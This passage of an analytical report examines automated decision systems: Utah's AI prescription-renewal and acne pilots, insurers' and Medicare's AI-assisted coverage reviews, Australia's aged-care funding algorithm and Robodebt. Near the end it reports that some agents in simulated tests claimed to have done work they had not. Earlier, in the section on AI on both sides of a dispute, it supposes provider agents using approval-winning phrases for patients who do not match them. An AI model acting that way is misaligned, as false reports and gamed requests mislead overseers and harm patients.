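Supporters of the pilot say the present system also harms patients. Doctronic's proposal cites a report that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, according to the office, while the AI system could renew a prescription in minutes. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that at the launch of further pilots in October, Dan Liljenquist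 of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, said up to 40% of current providers would retire by 2035.

Running out of medicine can harm patients. The office's memorandum cites an estimate that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths and $100–300 billion in avoidable health spending each year in the United States. The office argues that a safety assessment must count these harms as well as the AI's errors. This is sound in principle, since a refused or delayed renewal is also an adverse decision.

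But these national figures cover medication missed for any reason, including forgetting and deciding to stop. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Even that share includes people who can't afford their medicine, and an easier renewal doesn't lower its price.

The benefit of the pilot depends on how many of its users would otherwise have gone without their medication. A user who would have missed a month of blood pressure tablets gains a lot, while one who would have seen a doctor saves time but misses a chance for the doctor to notice a change in their health. In its early update, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It had received anecdotal reports of useful features, including round-the-clock service and support for several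 languages.

Mello (2026), a health law scholar at Stanford, agrees in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the problem is real. She notes that patients face physical and cost barriers to visiting a physician, and that doctors usually aren't paid for renewing prescriptions by email. She argues that the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than outright dismissal.

### Psychiatric refills and acne prescriptions

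Utah has since approved several more pilots. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The Utah Department of Commerce says the system must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. August AI, approved in October 2026, also handles renewals. It checks requests against Surescripts and screens patients for drug interactions, missed medication and suicide risk, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

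Nolla Health's acne pilot, which began on 5 October, goes further because its system issues first prescriptions, whereas Doctronic's repeats treatments that a clinician has already chosen. A patient fills in a medical questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Nolla's software then grades the acne, chooses a treatment and, if appropriate, writes a prescription.

Nolla's drugs, however, are much less dangerous. HealthDay (2026) reports that the pilot covers only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The system must block or escalate requests from patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. A wrong prescription will usually do little direct harm, although mistaking another skin condition for acne could delay the right treatment.

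| Pilot | Reviewed before dispatch | All reviewed afterwards | Later sampling | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed contract |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | 95% |

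Two physicians independently review each of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that the company must also have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval to advance to the next stage. In the last stage, a physician also reviews every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

In Doctronic's early results, the 91% agreement with the first physician is below both Nolla's and Legion's thresholds. The 97% figure would meet Nolla's threshold but not Legion's. The comparison is rough because the companies may not count agreement in the same way, but it shows that the result can depend on whether the state counts the first physician's verdict or lets a second physician settle the disagreement.

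Small samples also make the thresholds less strict than they look. A system with a true agreement rate of 91% would have about a one-in-ten chance of reaching 95% over 100 independent cases. Even if none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 3%. This uncertainty is more acceptable for acne creams than for blood thinners.

Nolla met the medical board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. This addresses one weakness of the Doctronic data, which came from the company's own reviewers, but automation bias can affect an independent physician too. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, still objects to AI practising medicine without a doctor and doubts that it can meet the standards required of humans.

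### Liability, growth and a licence for AI

According to TechTarget, Mello was also concerned that Doctronic's contract left it unclear how far the company would be accountable if the AI's prescribing errors injured patients. Two months after her commentary appeared, the office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice. The terms also limited most claims to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals.

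The FAQ now states that companies in the programme can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. These requirements address part of Mello's concern, because an injured patient has a company to sue and some assurance that it can pay.

The named physician's accountability is less clear. The FAQ describes this physician as accountable and says the usual licensing standards are unchanged. But under Doctronic's contract, the licensing division won't enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against someone solely for being the named prescriber. A patient could still bring a claim against the physician.

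Mello was also concerned about "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a system after an organisation has adopted it, without the scrutiny it received at the start. Doctronic hopes to add some injectable drugs to its list, and Oskowitz has told Perrone that he expects the system to take on other routine work, such as ordering and analysing tests. The AI office's director can approve amendments to the safety plan in writing after consulting the licensing division, and the contract doesn't require a new outside review each time. Adjusting the system to escalate less could change its risk even if the drug list stayed the same.

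The state's programme has also grown, with about 40 new proposals according to slides for the medical board. Each company needs its own agreement, so this growth is somewhat different from scope creep. Review before approval has also become stricter, and new proposals now go to third-party evaluators. Even so, the state approved first prescriptions before publishing an independent evaluation of renewals.

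Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's evidence was a study by its own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. No independent reviewers had assessed the study. Because it tested diagnosis, it provided little evidence of whether the system could tell when a long-standing prescription was no longer safe.

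In Health Affairs, Bressman proposed a licensing framework for medical AI, with common standards for deciding when a system is ready to practise. He compares medical AI today with medicine in the early twentieth century, before national standards for training and licensing. Utah is considering a similar model, in which a system would go through federally evaluated training and a state-monitored "digital residency", followed by continuing enforcement. Many of the bills to license AI medical services in Iowa, Idaho and other states instead follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI.

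A licence would set a standard for companies to meet before they treated patients, which Doctronic's contract did not do. But a licensed person's medical abilities usually change slowly, while a vendor can replace a model overnight. A model's accuracy can also change while its version name stays the same, as the tests of eligibility decisions showed. An AI licence would therefore have to apply to a particular version of the system and require new tests after any change that could affect its decisions.

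## Insurers' and Medicare's automated coverage decisions

Utah's pilots automate choosing or renewing a treatment. Software also helps American insurers and Medicare decide whether to pay for a treatment that a doctor has recommended. Lawsuits, journalists and a Senate inquiry have made some of these payers' internal records public. The records describe fixed rules, statistical predictions and AI-assisted review, but no agent that chooses its own steps. They are therefore more useful for understanding financial incentives and human review than for predicting how an agent would go wrong.

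### From request to care forgone

Under prior authorization, a doctor's office sends the payer a request with diagnosis and procedure codes and supporting records. The payer's staff or software check that the request is complete and compare it with the coverage criteria. The payer then approves or refuses it. After a refusal, the doctor can send the request again, ask to speak to one of the payer's clinicians (a "peer-to-peer" review) or appeal. If the refusal stands, the patient can pay for the treatment themselves, accept another treatment or go without.

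Some doctors don't appeal refusals, and some may stop recommending a treatment that payers often refuse. A count of refusals would miss the care that patients go without because nobody requested it. Payers can also refuse a claim after the treatment, when the dispute is over the bill.

Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, comes in two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for care directly and has rarely required approval in advance. Under 1% of Part B spending (mostly doctors' and outpatient services) needed it in 2023, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. In the other form, Medicare Advantage, private insurers run the plans and widely require advance approval. CHLPI's *Medicare Advantage Becoming a Disadvantage with Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that these plans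 cover 54% of eligible people.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth since 2020. In 2023 the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued, alleging that the tool overrode physicians' decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the central allegation, which is that the companies used an AI program to deny care in violation of members' insurance agreements.

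UnitedHealth says the software only predicts what care a patient is likely to need. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that the tool helps inform families and providers about those needs, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The tool's influence depended largely on how employees used its prediction. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays a report by the health news outlet STAT that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. Unless the goal applied to averages across many patients, it would have left clinicians almost no room to disagree, and the tool's nominal prediction would in practice have determined the length of stay.

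The court has not ruled on whether this happened. In February 2025 the judge let some of the claims proceed (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' requests for UnitedHealth documents in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The plaintiffs had until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August they were still opposing a late defence to their claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

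### Cigna's bulk review of claims

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, software that Cigna used to sort claims after treatment. It compared the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it, and sent claims that didn't match to a Cigna doctor to refuse. Former employees said that doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. According to company records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

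At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can read a medical record that quickly, so if the account is right, the matching rule in effect decided the claims and the doctors' signatures added little. This automation was rule-based, but the same could happen with an AI system whose refusals need only a signature.

Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for routine services and that nobody loses care, because the review comes after treatment. A patient may still have to pay the bill, or may avoid the test next time. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case continue but did not decide whether the reviews were lawful.

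### The Senate investigation

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Its majority staff published *Refusal of Recovery* in October 2024, using data and internal documents from the companies. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused these requests about three times as often as requests of all kinds, and Humana refused them more than 16 times as often.

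The report found these refusal rates, but the role of software is less certain. According to CHLPI's summary, the report concluded that refusals jumped after the insurers increased their use of AI. This doesn't establish that AI caused the rise, because the insurers could also have changed their criteria or which requests needed approval. The pandemic also disrupted hospital care in 2020, which makes that year a poor baseline. The companies used software to predict patients' needs and speed up reviews, but the report didn't show that the software made the final decisions. Nor did the report measure how many of the additional refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised its practices.

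### Medicare's WISeR model

On 1 January 2026 traditional Medicare began its own trial of AI-assisted review, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR). It will run in six states until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned each state to a technology company. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists the companies as Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

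The model covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and skin substitutes for wounds. It excludes emergency care. Published counts of the covered services range from 13 to 41, probably because some sources count groups of services and others count individual procedures.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the process in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). A provider can ask the company for approval before treating a patient. If the company approves, Medicare will generally pay. If the company refuses and the provider treats the patient anyway, Medicare will deny the claim, but the denial can be appealed. A provider can also treat the patient without asking, but the company then reviews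 the claim before Medicare pays.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal and every claim that arrives without an advance request. It sets no such condition for approving an advance request, so software can apparently approve one without human review. Cohere says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the programme. Used this way, the software approves some requests and sorts the rest for clinicians. Clinicians then know that the software did not approve the cases they see, and automation bias could make them more willing to refuse them.

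### How the companies earn money

The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves. For each qualifying refusal, CMS starts with the average regional cost of the service, applies a discount and the company's payment rate, and adjusts the result for quality. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* reports a claim by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that companies can collect up to 20% of the savings. At 20%, refusing a $1,000 service would earn the company about $200 before the discount.

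CMS believes that this payment arrangement doesn't reward unjustified refusals, according to DLA Piper (2026). A company isn't paid for a refusal that is overturned on resubmission or appeal. It earns at most one payment per patient for a given service, and must process unlimited resubmissions at its own expense. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

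These rules discourage refusals that someone will contest. If nobody contests a wrong refusal, the company earns as much from it as from a correct one unless an audit catches it. Low quality scores also reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF, which sued CMS for its records and based its account on about 1,000 pages released by September. A company with 1,000 qualifying refusals could make up for a 10% cut with about 111 more of the same value. The threat of removal may therefore be a stronger deterrent than the quality score.

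### The first months of WISeR

CMS expected decisions on advance requests within 72 hours, but the companies often took much longer. In October, EFF's lawsuit made public CMS's letters to four of the six companies. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that 459 cases at Genzeon were waiting for a decision letter in February, some for 23 days. Zyter had sent no decision letters, and Innovaccer's portal missed its extended opening date. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed schedule and technical problems that it said hadn't affected clinical review.

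Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit. In Washington, the state Virtix covers, the University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for steroid injections in April, according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office. Cantwell, a Democrat, has publicised hospitals' complaints about the programme.

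According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate could mean that the company was too strict, or that doctors in the state were requesting a lot of unjustified care or sending incomplete paperwork. CMS told Virtix in March that its pattern of denials raised questions about whether it was following programme guidance. Some doctors described patients in severe pain while they waited, but Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

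The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in JAMA, a medical journal, on 26 October. Neprash and Barnett used a large database of electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Use of steroid injections fell by 15% relative to the other states, and use of other targeted services by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which supports the conclusion that WISeR caused the fall.

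The reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Some of the early reduction may have been treatment delayed until the companies cleared their backlogs. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, interprets the result as a reduction in low-value care, although he accepts that some patients might benefit from these services. Neprash says the study can't determine whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also had no comparison group with prior authorization but without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of requiring prior authorization.

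### WISeR in Congress

In May the GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. In June House Democrats asked CMS for data on refusals, waiting times and appeals. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme.

The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on federal funding for WISeR a month before that vote, but the bill stalled. A temporary spending law, which expires on 11 December, kept the programme running. Hanson points out that the next spending bill gives opponents another chance to stop it. CMS has said it may add services and regions, and a 2025 planning document mentions air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. Delays like those in early 2026 would be much more dangerous for some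 of these than for a planned injection.

### What overturned appeals reveal about errors

Critics of automated refusals often cite the share that payers reverse on appeal. Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* reports that the House Democrats' letter quoted a 2018 finding by the health department's inspector general that 75% of appeals in Medicare Advantage succeeded. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that over 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, and present this as the tool's error rate. But the inspector general also found that patients and providers appealed only about 1% of refusals, and the other 99% may be very different from those appealed.

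Suppose a payer refuses 10,000 requests, 100 of the refusals are appealed, and 75 of the appeals succeed. If appeals always reach the right answer, at least 75 refusals were wrong. Nobody has checked the other 9,900, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.75% to 99.75%.

Narrowing this range requires knowing who appeals. If a wrong refusal is *r* times as likely to lead to an appeal as a right one, and *w* is the share of all refusals that are wrong, then *w*/(1 − *w*) = 3/*r*, because 75 appeals succeed for every 25 that fail.

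| Likelihood of appeal after a wrong refusal, compared with a right one | Share of all refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 86% |
| Equally likely | 75% |
| 10 times as likely | 23% |
| 30 times as likely | 9% |

Doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, which makes the lower estimates more plausible. But the people with the strongest claims may also be too ill to appeal, or may have no relative or doctor with the time to help. Appeals also don't always reach the right answer. A payer may reverse a reasonable refusal because the doctor has sent a missing test result, or concede a small claim because fighting it costs more. Nobody appeals an approval, so appeals can't be used to identify treatments that the payer approved but should have refused.

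A random sample of refusals avoids the selection problem. In 2022 the inspector general published a review of a random sample of refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers made in 2019. It found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the 75% success rate had applied to these refusals, wrong ones would have been about 20 times as likely as right ones to be appealed. An error rate of 13% is still serious, but it is far below 75% or 90%. Neither of the inspector general's reports separated out the refusals that involved software.

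### The payers' case

Payers argue that reviewing treatments in advance prevents waste, and that software can make the review faster and more consistent. The argument about waste has some force. The USC Schaeffer Center says prior authorization could reduce wasteful spending and steer patients away from unnecessary treatments, though it could also delay necessary ones. Traditional Medicare, for example, spent $10.3 billion on skin substitutes in 2024, and their average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. However, KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* attributes the growth in spending largely to higher prices. Medicare could pay less for each product without reviewing every patient's treatment.

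Software that immediately approves a straightforward request helps the patient. Insurers have also promised to standardise electronic requests by 2027 and require approval for fewer services, according to Undark (2026). WISeR's early record shows that fast software helps little if the portal doesn't work or nobody sends the decision letter. Those failures may be temporary, and they are little evidence of how accurate the AI is.

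Software can also apply the same criteria to every request, whereas two human reviewers may disagree. WISeR hasn't yet achieved this consistency across companies. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready, while Virtix refused more than half. Patients in Ohio and Washington were in the same national programme, but their chances of approval probably depended heavily on which company reviewed the request.

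### AI on both sides of a dispute

Providers also have reasons to automate. Initial refusals at CommonSpirit Health, a large hospital group, amount to $3 billion in billed charges and rose by 7% in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*. Language models can draft an appeal letter from a patient's record. An agent could also check whether a treatment needs approval, collect the evidence, file the request and respond to a refusal. The payer's system would compare the submission with its criteria and return a decision or a request for more evidence. According to Mondaq's *Medicare And Cybersecurity Changes To Prepare For In 2027* (2026), Medicare Advantage plans must support electronic requests and responses from January 2027. This should make these exchanges easier.

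There is little evidence on the effects in real disputes. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, provider and insurer agents failed joint tasks, but those tasks used invented cases.

Making appeals easier could help patients whose doctors now give up. If the share of refusals appealed rose from 1% to 20%, a payer would have 20 times as many appeals to answer. It might refuse fewer requests to limit that expense, or it might automate its answers to appeals too. Companies in WISeR would have a particular reason to do one or the other, because they pay for processing every resubmission.

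An error can also pass through both the provider's and the payer's automated systems. If a patient's record wrongly lists physiotherapy as a failed treatment, the provider's agent may cite it, the payer's system may accept it, and the patient may then have an operation that physiotherapy might have made unnecessary. A provider's agent could also learn which phrases win approval and use them in requests for patients whose conditions don't match them. And if agents appeal every refusal, including the correct ones, the share of successful appeals will fall even if the payer's decisions are no more accurate than before.

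## Inquiries and court cases on automated benefit decisions

Official inquiries and courts have reconstructed several benefit decision chains that ran with little human involvement, all of them rule-based. Some of their faults came from a fixed formula and might not recur in an AI agent, but others came from the rules about who could change a result and would affect an agent just as much.

The most recent inquiry concerns Australia's Support at Home programme, which since November 2025 has paid for care that helps older people stay in their homes. Its algorithm is rules-based, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that the health department is "not aware" of any AI in its aged care assessments and has no plans to use it.

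### From an interview to a level of funding

An assessor interviews the older person, usually at home, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. One algorithm converts the answers into a funding level. A second algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. Finally, another official, the assessment delegate, signs the decision.

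There are eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The priority category matters because people have to wait for their approved level of help. More than 106,000 were waiting on 30 June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

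The IAT combines 11 established assessment tools, each with its own error rate, and Hindustan Times warns that the errors compound. If each tool were right for 98% of people and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for about 80%. The other 20% or so would have at least one error, but not all of them would get the wrong funding, because some errors would be harmless or cancel out.

The formula's weights are a separate problem. Ideally, designers would set them by assessing many people, recording the care each turned out to need, and checking that this care led to good results. Hindustan Times found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support each set of answers implied. Replacing the formula with a machine-learning system trained on the same estimates would not fix this weakness.

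### The bar on override

Assessors could *override* the system, replacing its decision with their own, until the government removed this power against expert advice. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the group had meant the tool to include assessors' notes and adjustments.

The ban comes from the law rather than the software. According to an internal email published in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), delegates make two decisions under the Aged Care Act. They approve access to services under section 65 and set the classification level under section 78. When setting the level, they must follow the methods that the rules prescribe, which for Support at Home means using the algorithm.

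Aged Care Minister Sam Rae defended the arrangement in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). He said that a trained person always carries out the assessment, that only the application of the rules is automatic, and that a second person signs the result. This is accurate, but the second signature adds little protection. The delegate who signs can check whether the answers look right, but if they do and the funding is still plainly too low, the delegate has no lawful way to raise it.

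The government has a reasonable argument for the ban. Assessments under the previous arrangements were inconsistent, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *About aged care assessments*. Rae says that applying the same rules to everyone makes the system fair. The department also says that money for aged care is limited. If assessors could change levels freely, a sympathetic assessor might award more than a strict one for the same needs, and prejudice could affect whose levels they raised.

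However, a uniform formula only ensures that people with the same recorded answers get the same level, and those answers still depend on the interview. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two former assessors described corner-cutting, poor training and a move to phone or online interviews. Two accounts can't show how common these problems are, but a rushed interview does more harm when nobody can adjust the result afterwards.

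A uniform formula can also repeat one mistake for everyone with the same condition. Aged Care Guide reports that the IAT repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently people with motor neurone disease, which can destroy a person's ability to move within months, needed help. In June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. This should help people with that diagnosis, but those with other fast-progressing diseases must wait for officials to notice the same problem again. If assessors could override the IAT, they could correct the first such case.

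### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began examining complaints about the IAT in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports critics' objection that he was not investigating the algorithm directly. His report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

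The Commonwealth Ombudsman's findings concern the law, the department's explanations, its testing and its supervision of assessors. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) makes clear that the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one.

Anderson confirmed that assessors have no legal authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they consider a result clinically inappropriate. He said the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it created, and perhaps still did not. He also said a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

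Anderson also found that the public could not find out how the tool turned answers into results, and called it a "technological black box". The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. This lack of transparency is easier to fix in a rule-based system than in an agent, because anyone with the complete formula and a person's answers can recalculate the funding level.

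The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the funding algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, says he found no meaningful consultation on the current model. The trials may show that the questions work in an interview, but they can't show that the final formula gives people enough care, or what happens when assessors can no longer correct it.

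Supervision was weak too. The department did not enforce the quality-control terms in its contracts with the organisations that employ assessors, and it did not verify that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. It also made too little use of complaints to find faults. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and serious needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes this complaint and rightly notes that one family's experience does not show how the system performs overall.

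Complaint and review figures provide some indirect evidence. Officials counted 989 requests for review in the five months after 1 November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* by David Batt, an opposition MP who wants the override restored. The 170 requests were equivalent to less than 0.1% of the more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25.

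Rae cited a rate of half a percent for the 260,000 assessments between September and March as a sign that the tool fails few people. But that rate is more than five times the earlier one, and it doesn't measure how many results were wrong. The 1% appeal rate in Medicare Advantage had the same limitation. Many people don't know which answers led to their funding level, so they have little to base a challenge on. A reviewer bound by the same rules could correct a wrongly recorded answer, but presumably could not change a funding level that followed from accurate answers.

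Publicity may explain part of the rise in requests, since newspapers and politicians were discussing the tool's faults throughout this period.

### The ten recommendations and the government's response

The most important of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations is to change the law so that a delegate can substitute another decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. He also recommended clearer explanations of how to seek a review, stronger audits, and a comprehensive review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm. He saw a need for an independent clinical evaluation, which would address the question his inquiry left open.

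The report found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, the 2023 inquiry into an earlier automated welfare scheme. One was to give people plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and to make the business rules and algorithms public. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. If the government had done both before November 2025, outsiders could have examined the formula before the government used it to decide anyone's care.

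The department only "noted" the call for an override and pointed to a narrower route for referring complex cases. SocialMag says the government announced this route on 16 October, while UA.News says July. The minister described the route in a radio interview on 2 July, though he had not yet decided exactly who could start a referral. Any October announcement can therefore only have confirmed the plan or added detail. The government expects the route to open in January 2027.

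Rae said in July that a delegate who accepts the interview answers but thinks the funding formula has not worked for the person could refer the case to the head of the department, who would decide. He expected assessment organisations, rather than families, to start these referrals. He did not offer to reopen old results, so people already assessed would need a new assessment.

Referrals and overrides differ in who holds the power and how many cases the system can handle. The minister expects very few referrals, partly because so few people have asked for reviews. But at the pace of assessments he gave, delegates would make about 26,000 referrals a year if they disagreed with 5% of results. The 5% is only an illustration, but that many referrals could put the department under pressure to discourage them or decide them quickly. The existing review process allows 90 days, which is a long time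 for someone whose condition is getting worse. Anderson welcomed the new referral route but doubted it was enough.

Parliament was already pressing the government. On the same day as the interview, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, co-sponsored by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock. The governing Labor Party voted against the bill, which needs more than Senate passage to become law. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) calls it a "humiliation" for the government. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, attributes the minister's change of position to this pressure. According to Head Topics, a Senate committee's interim report also made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians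 override the algorithms.

The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, due in the first half of 2027. The Greens and several senators claim that the algorithm consistently gives people too little, but this will remain untested until the review is complete.

### Robodebt: an average treated as proof

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to look for welfare overpayments. It compared the income people had declared to the welfare agency with their tax records. The agency calculated benefits every fortnight, but the tax office usually held one income figure for the year. Where the declared income and tax records didn't match and the agency had no better information, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

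Suppose a student had no work and claimed benefits from July to December, then earned A$26,000 between January and June. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, although the student had truthfully declared nothing. This calculation did not harm people with steady pay, but it produced errors for those with irregular work, who are also the people most likely to move on and off benefits.

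Robodebt failed at the step of extracting facts, where the agency used averaged income instead of evidence of what someone had earned. Later steps made the mistake much more serious. Staff had once obtained payroll information from employers, but under Robodebt the agency wrote to people and left them to disprove the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the agency calculated a debt from the averaged income. It then took money from their current benefits or tax refunds, and passed some debts to private collectors.

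In 2021 the Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them.

Lawyers in the social services department advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Recipients complained in large numbers from the end of 2016. Tribunal members set aside individual debts, but the department did not appeal, so no court ruled on the method and it stayed in use. The Ombudsman's office examined the scheme in 2017 and recommended improvements without finding it unlawful. The government conceded only in November 2019, in a test case brought by Deanna Amato, that averaged income was not enough to establish her debt.

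The government then cancelled or refunded the debts and paid A$112 million in compensation under the 2021 settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Correcting the debts also caused problems. A later Ombudsman's investigation, quoted by Barnold Law (2021), mentions complaints about missing records, slow reassessments, interest charges and bankruptcy.

The averaging error came from a fixed rule. An agent might have detected that a student's income began in January, or asked an employer for the dates. It might also have filled the gap with a plausible estimate, much as some agents in simulated tests claimed to have done work they hadn't. The transfer of the burden of proof did not depend on how the software worked. An agency could use a very capable agent and still send the same letter and presume a debt.

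### Michigan's MiDAS: silence treated as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and opened a fraud case when it found a conflict. Some conflicts arose only because employers reported pay by the quarter and the software could spread it evenly over the weeks. A person who lost a job halfway through a quarter could then seem to have earned wages while claiming benefits.

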